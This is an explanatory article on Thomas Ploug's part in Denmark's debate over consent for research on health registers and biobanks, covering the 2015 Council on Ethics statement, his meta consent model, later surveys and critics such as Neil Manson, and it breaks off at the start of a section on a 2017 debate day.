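# Thomas Ploug in the Danish debate on health data and AI in health care

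## The Council on Ethics and Denmark's health registers before 2014

Thomas Ploug is a Danish philosopher and professor of data and AI ethics at Aalborg University. Since 2011 Ploug has taken part in Denmark's public debate over who may use patients' health data, for what purposes, and whether patients should have a say. Ploug first took part as a member of the Danish Council on Ethics (Det Etiske Råd), which advises the Danish parliament, and later as an academic commenting on trust in health records and on artificial intelligence in the health service.

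Danish hospitals, family doctors and authorities have built an unusual national resource by storing records and tissue from nearly the whole population for decades. Researchers can link material from the same person. Patients provided most of this material to get treatment. Research is a secondary use of it, meaning a use other than the treatment or administration for which the health service collected it. The debate is about what permission, if any, secondary use requires.

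### Ploug's seat and the Council's powers

Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Medlemmer af Det Etiske Råd* (2010), the health ministry's membership list for December 2010, gives Ploug's first term as 1 January 2011 to 31 December 2013. A committee of the Danish parliament had picked Ploug, then an associate professor, for the seat. Members serve three years and can serve one further term, according to Det Etiske Råd's *Årsberetning 2013*, the Council's annual report. Ploug was still on the Council in the spring of 2015, so there was a second term, which would have ended on 31 December 2016 under the three-year rule. Det Etiske Råd's current membership list, with appointments up to June 2026, does not include Ploug. Ploug has therefore spoken about health data since those years as a professor and not as a member of the Council.

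The Council dates from 1987 and has 17 unpaid members. In the 2010 list, the parliamentary committee fills nine seats, the health minister four, and the ministers for the environment, food, science and the economy one each. The health minister formally appoints all the members and must include both lay people and professionals. Ploug's fellow members in 2011 included a midwife, a farmer, a vet, a general practitioner and a former health minister.

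The Council advises parliament and public authorities and tries to start public debate. It does not make rules or approve research, but neither ministers nor parliament can tell it which issues to take up. In 2013 it held eleven ordinary meetings and answered 15 consultations, most of them on draft laws and regulations. Its members also spoke at more than a hundred events around the country.

Council members are free to disagree and often do. When the Council considered in 2013 whether hospitals should offer a potassium injection before a late abortion, it published three recommendations, one of which had a single supporter. Ploug chaired the working group for the Council's statement on research with health data, published as Det Etiske Råd's *Forskning i sundhedsdata og biologisk materiale i Danmark* (2015). The statement lists the members behind each disputed recommendation, which makes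 it possible to distinguish Ploug's position from the Council's.

### What the registers and biobanks hold

Three background papers accompanied the 2015 statement, one each on the facts, the law and the ethics. Together with the statement, Det Etiske Råd's factual and legal papers (both 2015) give a fairly full picture of the health data Denmark had collected by then.

The Danish health service files its data under the CPR number, a unique personal number that every citizen has. In *The Danish Debate on Research using Health Data and Biological Material*, a set of slides presenting the Council's view, Ploug (2015) pointed out that the number allows data to be linked across databases and biobanks. Without it, Denmark would have many large but separate collections.

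Statens Serum Institut, a state institute under the health ministry, keeps the national health registers. They cover people's use of the health service, vaccinations, medicine use, cancer and diabetes cases, and causes of death. Health researchers often combine them with Statistics Denmark's data on income and education. The registers draw on patient records, which doctors must by law write and the health service must store for at least ten years.

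Denmark also has large biobanks, which are organised collections of blood and tissue. One holds heel-prick blood from every child born in Denmark since 1982, about 2 million samples. The pathology bank has about 14 million tissue samples, the oldest about 50 years old, and receives around 750,000 more each year from the country's 14 pathology departments. Statens Serum Institut has about 4 million samples left over from tests for infectious disease, some nearly a century old.

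In a study from October 2014, researchers at Statens Serum Institut used the registers and the biobank to investigate why some children have fever seizures after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccination at 15 months and others do not. A child's risk of a fever seizure is 175 per cent higher than usual in the two weeks after the vaccination. The researchers matched the vaccination register against the national patient register to identify children with seizures soon after the vaccine, children with seizures at other times, and children with none. They then retrieved those children's newborn blood samples from the biobank and tested the genes of 2,000 children with seizures and 4,000 without. Particular gene variants explained part of the difference. The project cost about 7 million kroner, which is low for 6,000 participants, and other studies were to reuse the genetic data.

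Det Etiske Råd reported in the statement that Statens Serum Institut made at least 400 extracts of the data in 2014 for hospitals, universities, companies, ministries and patient associations. A single extract could cover several hundred thousand people, and over a year the institute passed on information about practically every Dane. It typically did not ask them, and the Council suspected that very few knew.

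### Three kinds of consent

Suppose a hospital tests a patient's blood for an infection, with the patient's consent, and some of the blood is left over. Danish rules let the hospital keep it without further consent, as long as there is a medical reason to do so. Some years later, a researcher wants to use that blood in a study of heart disease.

With specific consent, the researcher writes to the patient, describes one study and waits for a signature. A separate study of diabetes using the same blood sample would require another letter. With broad consent, the patient agrees once, perhaps at the time of the test, to many future studies, sometimes within a field such as cancer research. With presumed consent, the researcher may include people who have not objected, without asking them first, though they usually have a right to opt out.

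The problems with specific consent are mostly practical. Researchers who write to people commonly get replies from 30 to 50 per cent, or fewer. If the people who don't reply differ from those who do, the results may be wrong, a problem known as consent bias. Its seriousness seems to depend on the study. Det Etiske Råd's factual paper describes a Canadian stroke registry in which hospital death rates differed markedly between patients who consented and patients who did not, largely because many of those who did not had died or gone home before anyone could ask them. It also describes a Danish study of mothers and children in which researchers used the registers to look up women who had not joined, and found no distortion in the three associations they tested. Low response rates are therefore a reason to check for bias, but hardly a general argument against asking for consent.

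Broad consent avoids most of the letters, but nobody can tell the patient where the research will lead, so it is doubtful whether the consent is informed. Critics of presumed consent object to the name because they think it involves no consent, only compulsory participation that people can opt out of if they happen to find out how.

Danish law recognised only specific consent as valid for taking part in health research. A general advance agreement to future research had no legal force, although an ethics committee could consider it when deciding whether to let a project go ahead without asking people again. In practice, however, the handling of blood samples had moved far from this principle.

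### The rules from 1992 to 2014

Denmark made informed consent to health research a legal requirement in 1992. For about ten years before that, the medical profession had run research ethics committees by its own agreement. The 1992 act gave those committees legal powers and required them to check that participants gave free, explicit and written consent.

Research on registers had lighter rules from the beginning. Under the 1992 act, researchers had to notify a committee of register projects with a substantial biomedical element, but they needed consent only if the committee asked for it in special cases, such as a small project where contacting everyone was manageable. In 1996 parliament limited the duty to notify to projects that carried a health risk or some other burden for the people in them. The health minister, quoted in Det Etiske Råd's legal paper, argued that people whose data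 sit in a register must mainly have an interest in safe storage, so that nobody misuses the data. This argument leaves out people who trust the storage but object to the purpose of the research.

The largest change came with an act of May 2003, which exempted register research from ethics committee review unless it also used human tissue. The act let committees waive consent for research on tissue already in a biobank if the project brought no health risk or other burden, or if asking people would be impossible or disproportionately difficult. In the 2015 statement, the Council dates this power from 2004. An act in 2011 kept these rules and also exempted research on fully anonymous tissue from review.

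Waivers then became the normal outcome. The national ethics committee handled six applications in 2013 and granted five. Six is a small sample, but Det Etiske Råd drew the same conclusion about the committees in general from its correspondence with the national committee. It also remarked that the treatment of stored samples had come to resemble presumed consent. One important difference was that a committee still looked at each project and asked, among other things, whether the new purpose was far from the original one.

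There was no such committee for data without tissue. The data protection act allowed researchers to use sensitive information without consent if they used it only for scientific or statistical studies of significant importance to society and needed it to carry them out. Parliament had not defined these conditions, and in practice the authorities tended to assume that research by authorised researchers was important enough. Public institutions had to notify the Data Protection Agency (Datatilsynet), but they, not the agency, judged whether a project met the conditions. The rules for access to patient records were somewhat stricter, since a researcher needed approval from either an ethics committee or the national health authority.

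This division between tissue and data made less sense once laboratories could read a person's genes from a blood sample, because the result is data. Researchers could obtain a waiver and produce sensitive information from the blood, and others could then use that information without consent or ethical review. The national committee closed part of this gap in 2014 by requiring a new approval before anyone used genome data for a new purpose.

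People who wanted to opt out had one real option, the Tissue Use Register (Vævsanvendelsesregisteret), where a patient could record that hospitals may use stored samples only for the patient's own treatment. There was no equivalent for the health registers. In March 2015 the Tissue Use Register had 431 names in it.

Until 1 March 2014, people could have a mark called researcher protection put against their name in the civil register. It barred researchers from contacting them, but their data remained available. The number of people with this mark rose from 24 in 1999 to 795,873 in 2013, roughly one Dane in seven, compared with 431 in the tissue register. Much of the gap probably arose because researcher protection was easier to request. People could tick a box on the change-of-address form, while patients might learn of the tissue register from a leaflet on the ward. Some people may also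 have ticked the box without meaning much by it. Neither figure is good evidence of what Danes thought about research. The government abolished researcher protection because it was making representative surveys difficult, and argued that taking part in socially relevant research is part of being an engaged citizen.

### From technical rules to public quarrel

The Council's consultation replies in 2013 covered, among other things, the bill to end researcher protection and draft rules for clinical quality databases, which hospitals and doctors use to monitor treatment. According to its annual report, the Council based the replies on the principle that patients need a confidential space to voice worries about their health, and warned that putting management, control and efficiency first could break down trust. The replies were collective and had no names attached, so they cannot count as evidence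 of Ploug's personal view.

Meanwhile, news of data breaches interested the public more than any consultation reply did. In August 2012 hackers got into police registers containing personal numbers and had access for about four months. The IT supplier, CSC, learned of it only in January 2013, after the Swedish police raised a suspicion. In the autumn of 2013 Statens Serum Institut mistakenly gave a private research centre information on 84,000 people when the centre needed about 2,000 possible participants. The centre then sent 2,000 letters telling people that they had a diagnosis of heart disease, which many of them did not have. The Data Protection Agency, which had seen about 20 security breaches a year in 2003–2007, handled more than 80 in 2013. Since nobody had a duty to report breaches, the agency found out about them largely by chance, and nobody knew how many occurred in research.

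In the autumn of 2014, the public broadcaster Danmarks Radio revealed the case that hit the health service hardest. The Region of Southern Denmark, one of the regional authorities that run the hospitals, had for several years collected confidential diagnoses made by general practitioners across the country, beyond what the law permitted. The region gathered them in DAMD (Den Almenmedicinske Database, the general practice database) for analysis and research.

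In the DAMD case, a public authority had itself broken the rules for years in handling information that patients had given their own doctor. The police hack, by contrast, was a crime by outsiders, and the release of the 84,000 records was a blunder. General practitioners had worried for some years that the use of such information without consent was undermining their patients' trust. The Council knew of no Dane directly harmed by a leak from research, and DAMD does not change that. The Council feared a less direct harm, that patients who doubt their doctor will keep a confidence may hold things back or not come at all.

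The Council's working group on health data, chaired by Ploug, began its work in April 2014, about half a year before the DAMD story broke.

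## The 2015 statement on research using health data

Six people prepared the statement. The invitation to its launch, *Det Etiske Råd offentliggør udtalelse om forskning i sundhedsdata og biologisk materiale* by Ploug and Birkler (2015), lists Ploug; Jacob Birkler, an ethicist who chaired the Council; Gorm Greisen, a senior hospital doctor and the deputy chair; Poul Jaszczak, also a senior hospital doctor; Mickey Gjerris, an ethicist; and Lise von Seelen, a former member of parliament who had led a rehabilitation centre for torture victims. Morten Andreasen of the Council's secretariat wrote the text from their discussions, and the full Council adopted it at meetings in March and April 2015. The Council thanked 18 outside people for their help, including Søren Holm, a professor at the University of Manchester who was working with Ploug on the consent model that most members went on to recommend.

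The Council organised the statement around four values: benefit and solidarity, privacy, trust, and self-determination. All 17 members thought all four were important but weighted them differently.

### Benefit and solidarity

Det Etiske Råd argued that register research saves lives and that more complete data generally make for better research. Its example was a fraudulent 1998 study that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Many parents had refused the vaccine by the time the fraud was discovered, and measles epidemics later killed people in Europe and the United States. A study based on the Danish health registers helped to refute the link.

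On a utilitarian view, a small risk to many people can be worth taking for a large gain to others. The Council thought this might well hold for health data, but whether it does depends on facts that are hard to get, such as how much the research improves treatment, how likely and harmful leaks are, whether people lose trust when they have less say, and who gets the profits.

Solidarity is a separate reason, since people who benefit from a shared health service arguably have some duty to let their data help other patients, at least when the risk is low. The Council did not conclude that the state should force anyone to take part. It also found the duty more doubtful when a company profits, which mattered because the government wanted the data to create growth and jobs as well as knowledge. Nobody expects companies to show solidarity in return. But companies do provide medicines, jobs and tax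 revenue, and it may be unfair to want these without helping to produce them.

### Privacy

Researchers seldom need names, so the usual protection is to remove them. In 2012 a researcher and a student showed how weak this protection can be by correctly guessing the identities of 50 people whose DNA international research projects had published anonymously. According to Det Etiske Råd's factual paper (2015), they searched public family-tree databases for Y-chromosome sequences that are characteristic of a family, which gave them surnames. They then identified individuals using details the projects had published, such as age and home state, and some further searches, for example in death notices.

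Danish registers are usually pseudonymised rather than anonymous. Statistics Denmark replaces the personal number with a serial number but keeps a code that connects the two, so it can re-identify people. Most people face little risk from this, since identifying someone takes effort and few would try. Politicians and celebrities are more exposed, and the risk grows the longer an institution keeps the data and the more people have access to it.

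Det Etiske Råd gave several reasons why such exposure is wrong. Information about mental illness or inherited disease affects how others see a person, and it is hard to maintain a view of oneself that conflicts with what everyone else knows. Employers, insurers and banks may also use the information to discriminate. The Council held that small children and permanently incapacitated patients have a claim to privacy too, although they cannot ask for it. Consent does little to protect them, so this argument supports other protections.

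The evidence of carelessness is stronger than the evidence of harm. Over four years Statistics Denmark recorded 88 security breaches by users of its data, and ten were so serious that it shut an institution out for up to five months. According to Det Etiske Råd, researchers also asked Statens Serum Institut every year for permission to study data they should already have deleted. Neither institution had seen anyone misuse data for personal gain. These figures support stricter handling of data more clearly than they support consent, since asking for consent does not make researchers more careful. The Council linked these problems to consent by arguing that people should decide for themselves whether to run a risk that nobody can remove.

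### Trust

The British government had planned to open patients' data to research through a project called care.data, but the project stalled in 2014 because the public did not trust it. More than a year after the planned launch, the authorities had not dared to start even a limited trial.

Det Etiske Råd cited a European survey on biobank research, published by Gaskell and colleagues in 2013, in which 41 per cent of Danes would accept broad consent, where permission is given once. This was the second-highest share in Europe, but 51 per cent of Danes preferred specific consent, so both sides in the Council could use the figures. The Council knew of no study of what Danes thought about the use of their health data in general, beyond biobanks.

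In countries where people trusted biobanks more, they were also more willing to take part and less insistent on specific consent. The Council concluded that trust directly affects what researchers can do. That is plausible, but a comparison between countries cannot show that people in one country would become more willing to take part if they trusted biobanks more.

Trust also depends on who does the research. In a British study cited in Det Etiske Råd's ethics paper, 66 per cent of people had great or complete trust in university researchers, compared with 34 per cent for government researchers and 32 per cent for industry researchers. According to the Council, people tend to see their contribution as a kind of gift and expect it to produce something everyone can share. They may be disappointed if a government promotes the same data as a source of economic growth.

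### Self-determination

Medical research usually requires stronger consent than treatment because it is not done for the participant's own benefit. The law had mainly covered physical risk, which is almost absent when researchers use a database. Det Etiske Råd argued that leaks, unwanted news about inherited disease and the spread of confidential information are also burdens, so it was getting harder to call register research risk-free.

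Some people object to a project's purpose, however safe the project is. In the ethics paper, Det Etiske Råd gave the examples of people who do not want to contribute to commercial research, to genetic research that makes healthy people think of themselves as ill, or to studies of racial differences that racists could exploit. Removing a person's name from the data does not address such an objection. Det Etiske Råd also considered the idea, which goes back to John Locke, that people own their bodies, and the possibility that this ownership extends to their tissue and the information in it.

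Consent often works badly in practice. Many people agree to research without studying what it involves, because they trust the researchers or do not understand the information, so researchers may be wrong to treat a signature as proof of support. Defenders of broad consent also argue that it is paternalistic to make people consider every project when they would rather leave the matter to an ethics committee. The ethics paper asked in response: if 80 per cent of people would rather not be asked, is that a reason to take the choice away from the other 20 per cent?

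### How meta consent works

Meta consent lets people choose how researchers should ask for their consent. The idea was originally Ploug's, and he and Holm set it out in *Meta consent*, an article published in the medical journal BMJ on 7 May 2015, six days before the Council launched its statement. The Council's majority recommended a simpler version of the model.

In the Council's version, citizens choose whether to give broad consent or receive a specific request every time for each main kind of data, namely patient records, register data and biological material. They register their choices electronically, through the health portal sundhed.dk or the digital mailbox e-Boks, perhaps when they turn 18, and can change them at any time.

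Ploug and Holm proposed giving citizens four options: a request for each project through a web platform, broad consent, blanket consent to everything, and blanket refusal. Citizens could also distinguish between public and private research, commercial and non-commercial, and national and international. Before anyone chose, the health authorities would decide whether some research was so important, or so harmless, that it needed no consent. Depending on that decision, citizens could have a say over most research or almost none.

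Suppose a woman turns 18 and logs in. She gives broad consent to all health research on her register data, but only to cancer research on her blood samples. Her patient records contain notes about an eating disorder, so she chooses specific consent for those records. Over the next few years, researchers from four projects ask to use her data.

| Project | Result |
|---|---|
| Side effects of a medicine, using registers | Researchers use her data without contacting her |
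| Breast cancer, using stored blood | Researchers use her sample without contacting her |
| Heart disease, using stored blood | Her broad consent does not cover this, so they ask her |
| Depression, using registers and patient records | They ask her, because her stricter choice applies |

The last row follows the BMJ article's rule that the most restrictive choice applies when a project falls into several categories. If the woman later reads about a company using register data and dislikes it, she can switch her register data to specific consent. The change would probably affect only new research. Under the rules at the time, people who withdrew from a biobank project could not withdraw data it had already produced.

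If people never log in to make a choice, Ploug and four other members of the majority (Lene Kattrup, Steen Valentin, Jørgen Carlsen and Signe Wenneberg) would let researchers include them under presumed consent, unless an ethics committee found that the project would burden them significantly. The other seven members of the majority did not support this, and the statement contains no alternative rule from them. In the article, Ploug and Holm suggested making the choice compulsory at 18. For those who still failed to choose, they proposed reminders from health staff or on public websites, or a default of broad consent.

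### Twelve members against five

Twelve members recommended meta consent: Ploug, the four just named, von Seelen, Jaszczak, Gjerris, Christopher Arzrouni, Christian Borrisholt Steen, Signild Vallgårda and Christina Wilson. Five did not: Birkler, Greisen, Kirsten Halsnæs, Karen Stæhr and Lillian Bondo. The working group also split, four to two, with the Council's chair and deputy chair in the minority.

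All 17 members of Det Etiske Råd agreed that informed consent alone does not protect citizens or research well enough. A minority of five wanted to keep existing consent practice and base trust on legal and ethical review and up-to-date data security. They argued that if many people are not interested in the details of research, or find them hard to follow, another set of choices will not protect them. Somebody competent would still have to check whether a project is sound, whether the data are secure and whether it needs a new consent.

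Consent bias and cost strengthen their case. If bias leads a study to the wrong conclusion about a treatment, patients suffer. Contacting hundreds of thousands of people is slow and expensive, and building the new system would also cost money. An ethics committee also scrutinizes a project more closely than most citizens would.

The majority replied that bias is serious in some studies and negligible in others, so it cannot justify limiting everyone's right to consent. Denmark already had a personal number for each citizen and a public digital mailbox, which would make consent requests cheaper. People who trust researchers could give broad consent and avoid repeated requests, and people with objections would get a real choice. Researchers would also have a reason to earn trust, since it would bring them more broad consents. Ploug and Holm added that people who receive only the requests they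 care about are less likely to agree out of habit, a problem they called routinisation. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017), they also argued that involving people in these decisions protects their trust in health staff.

The majority was probably too confident about participation. It said researchers had no reason to doubt Danes' support, but the BMJ article cited studies in which between 40 and 90 per cent of people agreed to secondary use of their health data. If Danes chose as they had answered in the biobank survey, 41 out of 100 would give broad consent and 51 would want specific requests. If 30 to 50 per cent of those 51 replied to a given request, and all who replied said yes, a study would include about 56 to 67 of the 100. Ploug's rule for non-responders would not add those who didn't reply, because it covers only people who never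 made a choice, and these people chose to be asked.

This estimate is crude, because digital requests might get more replies than letters, and many people might want specific consent for only one kind of data. Ethics committees could also keep granting waivers, but they would be overruling people who had expressly asked to decide for themselves. The minority's proposal relies on committees, but they reviewed register research only when the project also used tissue.

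### What all the members recommended

To partly close that gap, the members of Det Etiske Råd jointly recommended that the law treat research on particularly sensitive data, with genetic data as the main example, like research on biobanks, both in official review and in self-determination. Det Etiske Råd noted in 2018 that genetic data on a hard disk are easier to copy and share than the same information in a blood sample. In the 2015 statement, the members also recommended that any project with more than a minimal privacy risk get something closer to an ethical review, by a suitable and as far as possible impartial group.

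On security, the Council wanted fewer people to have access to individual records, even pseudonymised ones. For high-risk studies, it preferred that researchers work on the data inside the institution that holds them, as Statistics Denmark already required. It also wanted the law to stop treating anonymising data as equivalent to deleting them. Experts had told the Council that the Data Protection Agency lacked the resources to supervise properly and that penalties were very weak. The Council therefore called for more systematic supervision and tougher sanctions, including temporary loss of access to data. It wanted institutions' breaches recorded and published, without naming individual researchers. After the DAMD case, it suggested considering an amnesty to let institutions bring unlawful data collections within the law.

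The 2015 statement recommended that citizens be able to find out which research uses their data, who has applied for access and how to opt out. It also recommended that people be able to opt out whenever researchers rely on presumed consent or a waiver, and that the authorities find out whether Danes know about this option. These recommendations would have given citizens considerably more control even if parliament had rejected meta consent.

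The Council also opposed trade in data and tissue held by public bodies. Gjerris's one reservation was that if companies earn money from such collections, society should share in it, by direct payment if that works best. Ploug and eleven others also opposed trade in privately held collections. They feared that people would stop giving data freely once they learned that others were paid for theirs. This was a different group of twelve from the one behind meta consent, and it included all five members of the minority. No member objected to companies developing and selling products based on the research.

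### Reactions and the talk to the World Medical Association

Ploug and Birkler (2015) sent the statement to three parliamentary committees on 7 May, the day the BMJ article appeared. On 13 May the working group presented it at a lunch in the parliament building for Danish and European politicians, regional politicians and journalists. Ploug, as chair of the group, was to introduce the recommendations, including the one Birkler had voted against.

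Medical researchers disliked the majority's proposal. The health faculty at the University of Southern Denmark discussed it on 1 September 2015. According to the minutes (Syddansk Universitet, 2015), the research councils and the medical societies agreed with the Council's minority that meta consent should not cover routinely collected register data, because this would harm research without helping citizens. This second-hand account puts the minority's view more harshly than the statement does, but it points to an ambiguity in the proposal. The majority asked for consent to research on tissue and "particularly sensitive" health data, but listed register data in general among the areas that meta consent would cover.

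Two months before the launch, the health minister, Nick Hækkerup, answered a question in parliament about an article arguing that informed consent does not solve the ethical problems of data registration. In his reply (Ministeriet for Sundhed og Forebyggelse, 2015), he called the article interesting and nuanced, and stressed a clear legal basis, security and openness about how the health service uses data. He had invited all the parties to talks on the subject, but proposed no new right to consent. His priorities were closer to the minority's than to Ploug's.

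On 5 October 2015 Ploug presented the debate to the World Medical Association, the international federation of national medical associations. His slides follow the statement's four values, with challenges and recommendations for each. He added an argument the statement had not developed: privacy protects people from pressure by the state or other groups to live healthily by someone else's standards. On another slide he wrote that people accept only limited violations of privacy and autonomy, even to postpone death. He put a question mark after "Harder sanctions", although the Council had recommended them outright.

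On consent, the slides recommend digital platforms and "new models", and list specific, broad, open, presumed and meta consent without ranking them. They do not mention the vote, though Ploug may have explained it aloud. The title presents the issues "as seen by the Danish Council of Ethics", and a foreign doctor could not tell from the slides that five members, including the chair, had wanted to keep the existing consent practice.

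## Consent and trust in health records after 2015

In 2015 a majority of the Council recommended meta consent, in which people choose in advance how researchers must ask for their permission, but it did not become law. Ploug and Holm kept defending it and collected evidence, first on whether people could make these choices, and then on whether Danes who trust the health service still want a say.

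### The smartphone study

The Council's minority had doubted that more choices would help people who already find the details of research hard to follow. Ploug and Holm tested the choices in a smartphone app for *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*. In May 2016 the polling company TNS Gallup invited 1,000 people from its Danish panel, a random sample that matched the adult population by gender, age and region. Of these, 188 had no smartphone or tablet and 407 declined. The task was completed by 221 people, 118 women and 103 men, with an average age of 51.

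Users first read how the health service collects data and what researchers may do with the data. They then chose one of the model's four options, once for each of four kinds of data and once for each of five kinds of research. Before confirming, they saw an estimate of how many requests they would get and how much their choices would limit research. The table gives the percentage of the 221 users who chose each option.

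| | Refuse all | Ask every time | Broad consent | Blanket consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | <1 | 41 | 18 | 41 |
| Health registers | 1 | 33 | 19 | 46 |
| Data from samples | <1 | 38 | 18 | 44 |
| Other registers | 1 | 44 | 21 | 34 |
| Public research | 1 | 30 | 24 | 45 |
| Private commercial research | 4 | 62 | 19 | 15 |
| Private non-commercial research | 2 | 51 | 24 | 24 |
| Danish research | 2 | 36 | 24 | 38 |
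| International research | 3 | 55 | 21 | 21 |

Hardly anyone refused. People cared more about who was doing the research than about what kind of data it used. Sixty-two per cent wanted to be asked about every commercial project, while 30 per cent wanted this for public research.

The figures are more favourable to researchers than those from the earlier biobank survey, in which 51 per cent of Danes preferred specific consent. Suppose again that 30 to 50 per cent of people answer a request and that all of them agree. A study of health registers would then include roughly 76 to 82 people out of 100, provided it fell within everyone's broad consent. A commercial study would include about 53 to 65, which is low enough to make consent bias a serious concern.

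About 83 per cent of users found the types of consent easy or very easy to understand, and 89 per cent thought it important to offer Danes these choices. Half of the users finished within four and a half minutes. But people can think they understand broad consent when they do not, and Ploug and Holm acknowledged that later studies should test this. The users were somewhat better educated than average, and the people who declined probably included many of those the minority had in mind.

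A proof of concept like this can show that willing people can complete the app's screens. The app had no system behind it to send requests from real projects, so the study could not show how many people would answer them or whether they would start to agree out of habit. It also could not show what a national system would cost. Users also knew their choices had no effect.

### Trust and the wish to decide

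Ploug and Holm had argued that asking people for consent protects their trust in health staff. In *Control, trust and the sharing of health information*, Holm, Kristiansen and Ploug (2021) used a survey from August 2017 to examine the possible objection that Danes already trust health staff, so there is no need to ask. The Danish Consumer Council sent the questions to 3,278 members of its panel, and 994 answered.

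Most respondents trusted their general practitioner (88 per cent), hospitals (80 per cent) and researchers (78 per cent) to treat their data confidentially. Nine in ten thought research on patient data was important. Yet 53 per cent wanted to decide for themselves whether their general practitioner's data about them could be used for research. Another 32 per cent saw no need to be asked, and 11 per cent would leave the decision to their doctor.

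In the same survey, 53 per cent agreed that if they trust data protection in the health service, nobody needs to ask them before passing their data to researchers, and 34 per cent disagreed. Holm and colleagues' conclusion that trust cannot replace the control that consent provides thus seems too strong for the population as a whole. Some respondents must therefore have said both that they wanted to decide and that trust would make asking unnecessary, perhaps because they were imagining more trust than they had.

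People with a chronic illness were no less interested in control than others, which counts against the idea that patients are happy to leave these decisions to researchers. More than half of the respondents were over 60, and older people cared less about control, so the survey may understate how many Danes want it.

None of this shows that control creates trust. To show that, researchers would have to compare people before and after they gained more control, or compare places with different rules. Holm and colleagues accepted that politicians might keep ignoring the wish for control without trust in researchers breaking down, but they thought trust in the whole system of data collection could suffer.

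### Records that many health workers can open

The survey concerned research, so it bears only indirectly on treatment. In treatment, staff in different parts of the health service can look up the same patient's electronic records. If a patient tells their general practitioner about a drinking problem, hospital staff may be able to read about it too. More respondents trusted their general practitioner than trusted hospitals, which suggests that some patients would mind this.

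The Danish rules rely on limits to access and a right to refuse, rather than on asking for consent before every look-up, which would slow treatment and could put patients at risk. According to PLO (2025), the general practitioners' organisation, staff may open a patient's data only if they are currently treating the patient and the treatment requires it. In *Sundhed i fremtiden* (2018), a plan for health data, the government promised patients better ways to see who had opened their records and to block access through the health portal sundhed.dk. Staff can override a block for weighty reasons.

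Five years later, refusals still did not work properly. The Danish Health Data Authority described the problem in its 2023 plan for handling consent and refusals, *Målbillede for samtykke og frabedelse i forbindelse med databehandling på sundhedsområdet*. Patients must be able to block staff from retrieving any of their health information, even if, in the extreme case, the health service then cannot treat them. But refusals did not promptly take effect in all the relevant systems, and few citizens knew what they could refuse. The authority warned that this could make people lose trust in digital health care. The warning is close to Ploug's view that trust depends on control, though it is not a measurement of trust.

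### The circumcision register

The majority's trust may do little to reassure a minority that expects hostile research. In *Informed consent and registry-based research*, Ploug and Holm (2017) used a Danish register of ritual circumcisions as their example.

In 2013 the health minister decided that doctors must report every ritual circumcision of a boy, together with his personal number. The health authorities had estimated 1,000 to 2,000 Muslim and about 15 Jewish cases a year. The main purpose of the reporting was to allow research into the consequences, including complications. The register did not record religion, but researchers could easily deduce it from the boy's name, the timing of the operation and the parents' immigration status.

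Statens Serum Institut collected the data from early 2014 until July 2015, when a new minister stopped it because the register lacked the Data Protection Agency's permission. The ministry then dropped the register, but in December 2016 it required doctors to report all male circumcisions to the national patient register, which gives researchers much the same opportunities.

Ploug and Holm took no position on circumcision or on whether the register should exist. They argued that it could harm the boys and their families even if researchers never knew their names. An official register marks the practice as a possible problem. This puts pressure on religious parents and may add to the stigma that Muslims already face, in a country where 74 per cent of people polled wanted a ban. Circumcised men may start to worry about their sexual health and come to see a religious act as a medical event. Singling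 out one minority custom may also be discriminatory, since many sports carry similar risks. Many researchers in the field have strong views for or against circumcision, so families could reasonably doubt their objectivity.

Removing names does not reduce these harms, because researchers can stigmatise a group without identifying anyone in it. An ethics committee could consider the harms, but Ploug and Holm doubted that it could judge how a young Muslim man experiences them. They expected similar problems in research on psychiatric illness, sexually transmitted disease and ethnicity.

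The example is a good argument against the claim that research on anonymous data cannot harm anyone, but a weaker one for consent. If one family refuses and the others agree, researchers can still publish a finding that stigmatises every circumcised man. Consent does let people avoid contributing to research they reject. But parents would give it on behalf of their sons, and parents whose son had complications might be the least willing, which would bias the results. The collection also ended in 2015 because it lacked a permit, not because anyone refused.

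### Neil Manson's objection

In *The biobank consent debate* (2018), Neil Manson, a philosopher at Lancaster University, argued that people having good reasons to want a say does not oblige researchers to let them design the consent procedure. He accepted that meta consent wrongs nobody and may suit people's varied preferences better than one fixed model. But he argued that biobanks have no duty to offer it just because participants would like it, just as they have no duty to give participants a free laptop.

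Manson's practical objection was cost. A biobank that offers meta consent has to track everyone's choices. It must also be ready to ask every participant about every project, since anyone may switch to specific consent at any time. If 30,000 people have chosen specific consent, researchers can't use any of their samples in a project until the donor consents to it. Manson had no cost figures, but thought meta consent would probably be more expensive than even specific consent for everyone.

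Ploug and Holm had also appealed to autonomy, and Manson answered with an example about lending a camera. A friend who borrows the camera and breaks the agreed conditions wrongs the owner. But if the friend explains beforehand that he will be out of reach and can't ask before each use, the owner is free to say no. Manson argued that a biobank offering only broad consent is like the friend in the second case, because it makes an honest offer that people can decline. Researchers must give people the information they need to judge the offer, but they have no general duty to promote people's autonomy, just as they have no duty to fix a participant's leaking roof because worrying about it makes it harder to decide. Manson allowed that meta consent might help recruitment or public trust, which would be practical reasons to consider paying for it.

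Ploug and Holm replied in an article with the same main title, *The biobank consent debate* (2019). They called Manson's account of the costs incomplete and misleading, and argued that he defended broad consent with an analogy that misrepresents how biobank research works. Manson again argued in *The case against meta-consent* (2020) that meta consent is permissible but burdensome, and that funders have no ethical reason to pay for it. He thought the reply had only strengthened his case.

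Ploug and Holm argued in *The ‘Expiry Problem’ of broad consent for biobank research* (2020) that broad consent goes out of date as the methods, purposes, data and governance of research change. In the camera example, the friend keeps the camera for decades and finds uses for it that nobody had imagined when the owner agreed. They proposed a national consent platform, which they said would solve this problem and avoid Manson's objections about cost.

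A national platform would presumably spare each biobank from building its own system, but the state would have to pay for it and researchers would still have to wait for replies. Meta consent does not by itself remove the expiry problem, because many people would choose broad or blanket consent. Solving that problem would depend largely on the reminders to revisit old choices that Ploug and Holm proposed in 2017, but a biobank with ordinary broad consent could send reminders too.

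Manson's example also has a limit in Denmark, because the owner of the camera can refuse to lend it, whereas researchers use Danes' register data without asking. Manson explicitly left such data aside, and his argument does not justify using them without consent. It does suggest that a right to say no might be enough, without a menu of options. Ploug addressed research on patient records directly in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020). He rejected three arguments for dropping consent: that people have a duty to help others when it costs them little, that the research does no harm, and that asking for consent biases the results.

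### Kappel and Ploug at the Council's debate day

Klemens Kappel, a philosophy professor at the University of Copenhagen, doubted that consent should be central to the regulation of health data. On 6 November 2017, he and Ploug spoke in the parliament building at the Council's debate day on big data and wearables, such as watches that record health data.

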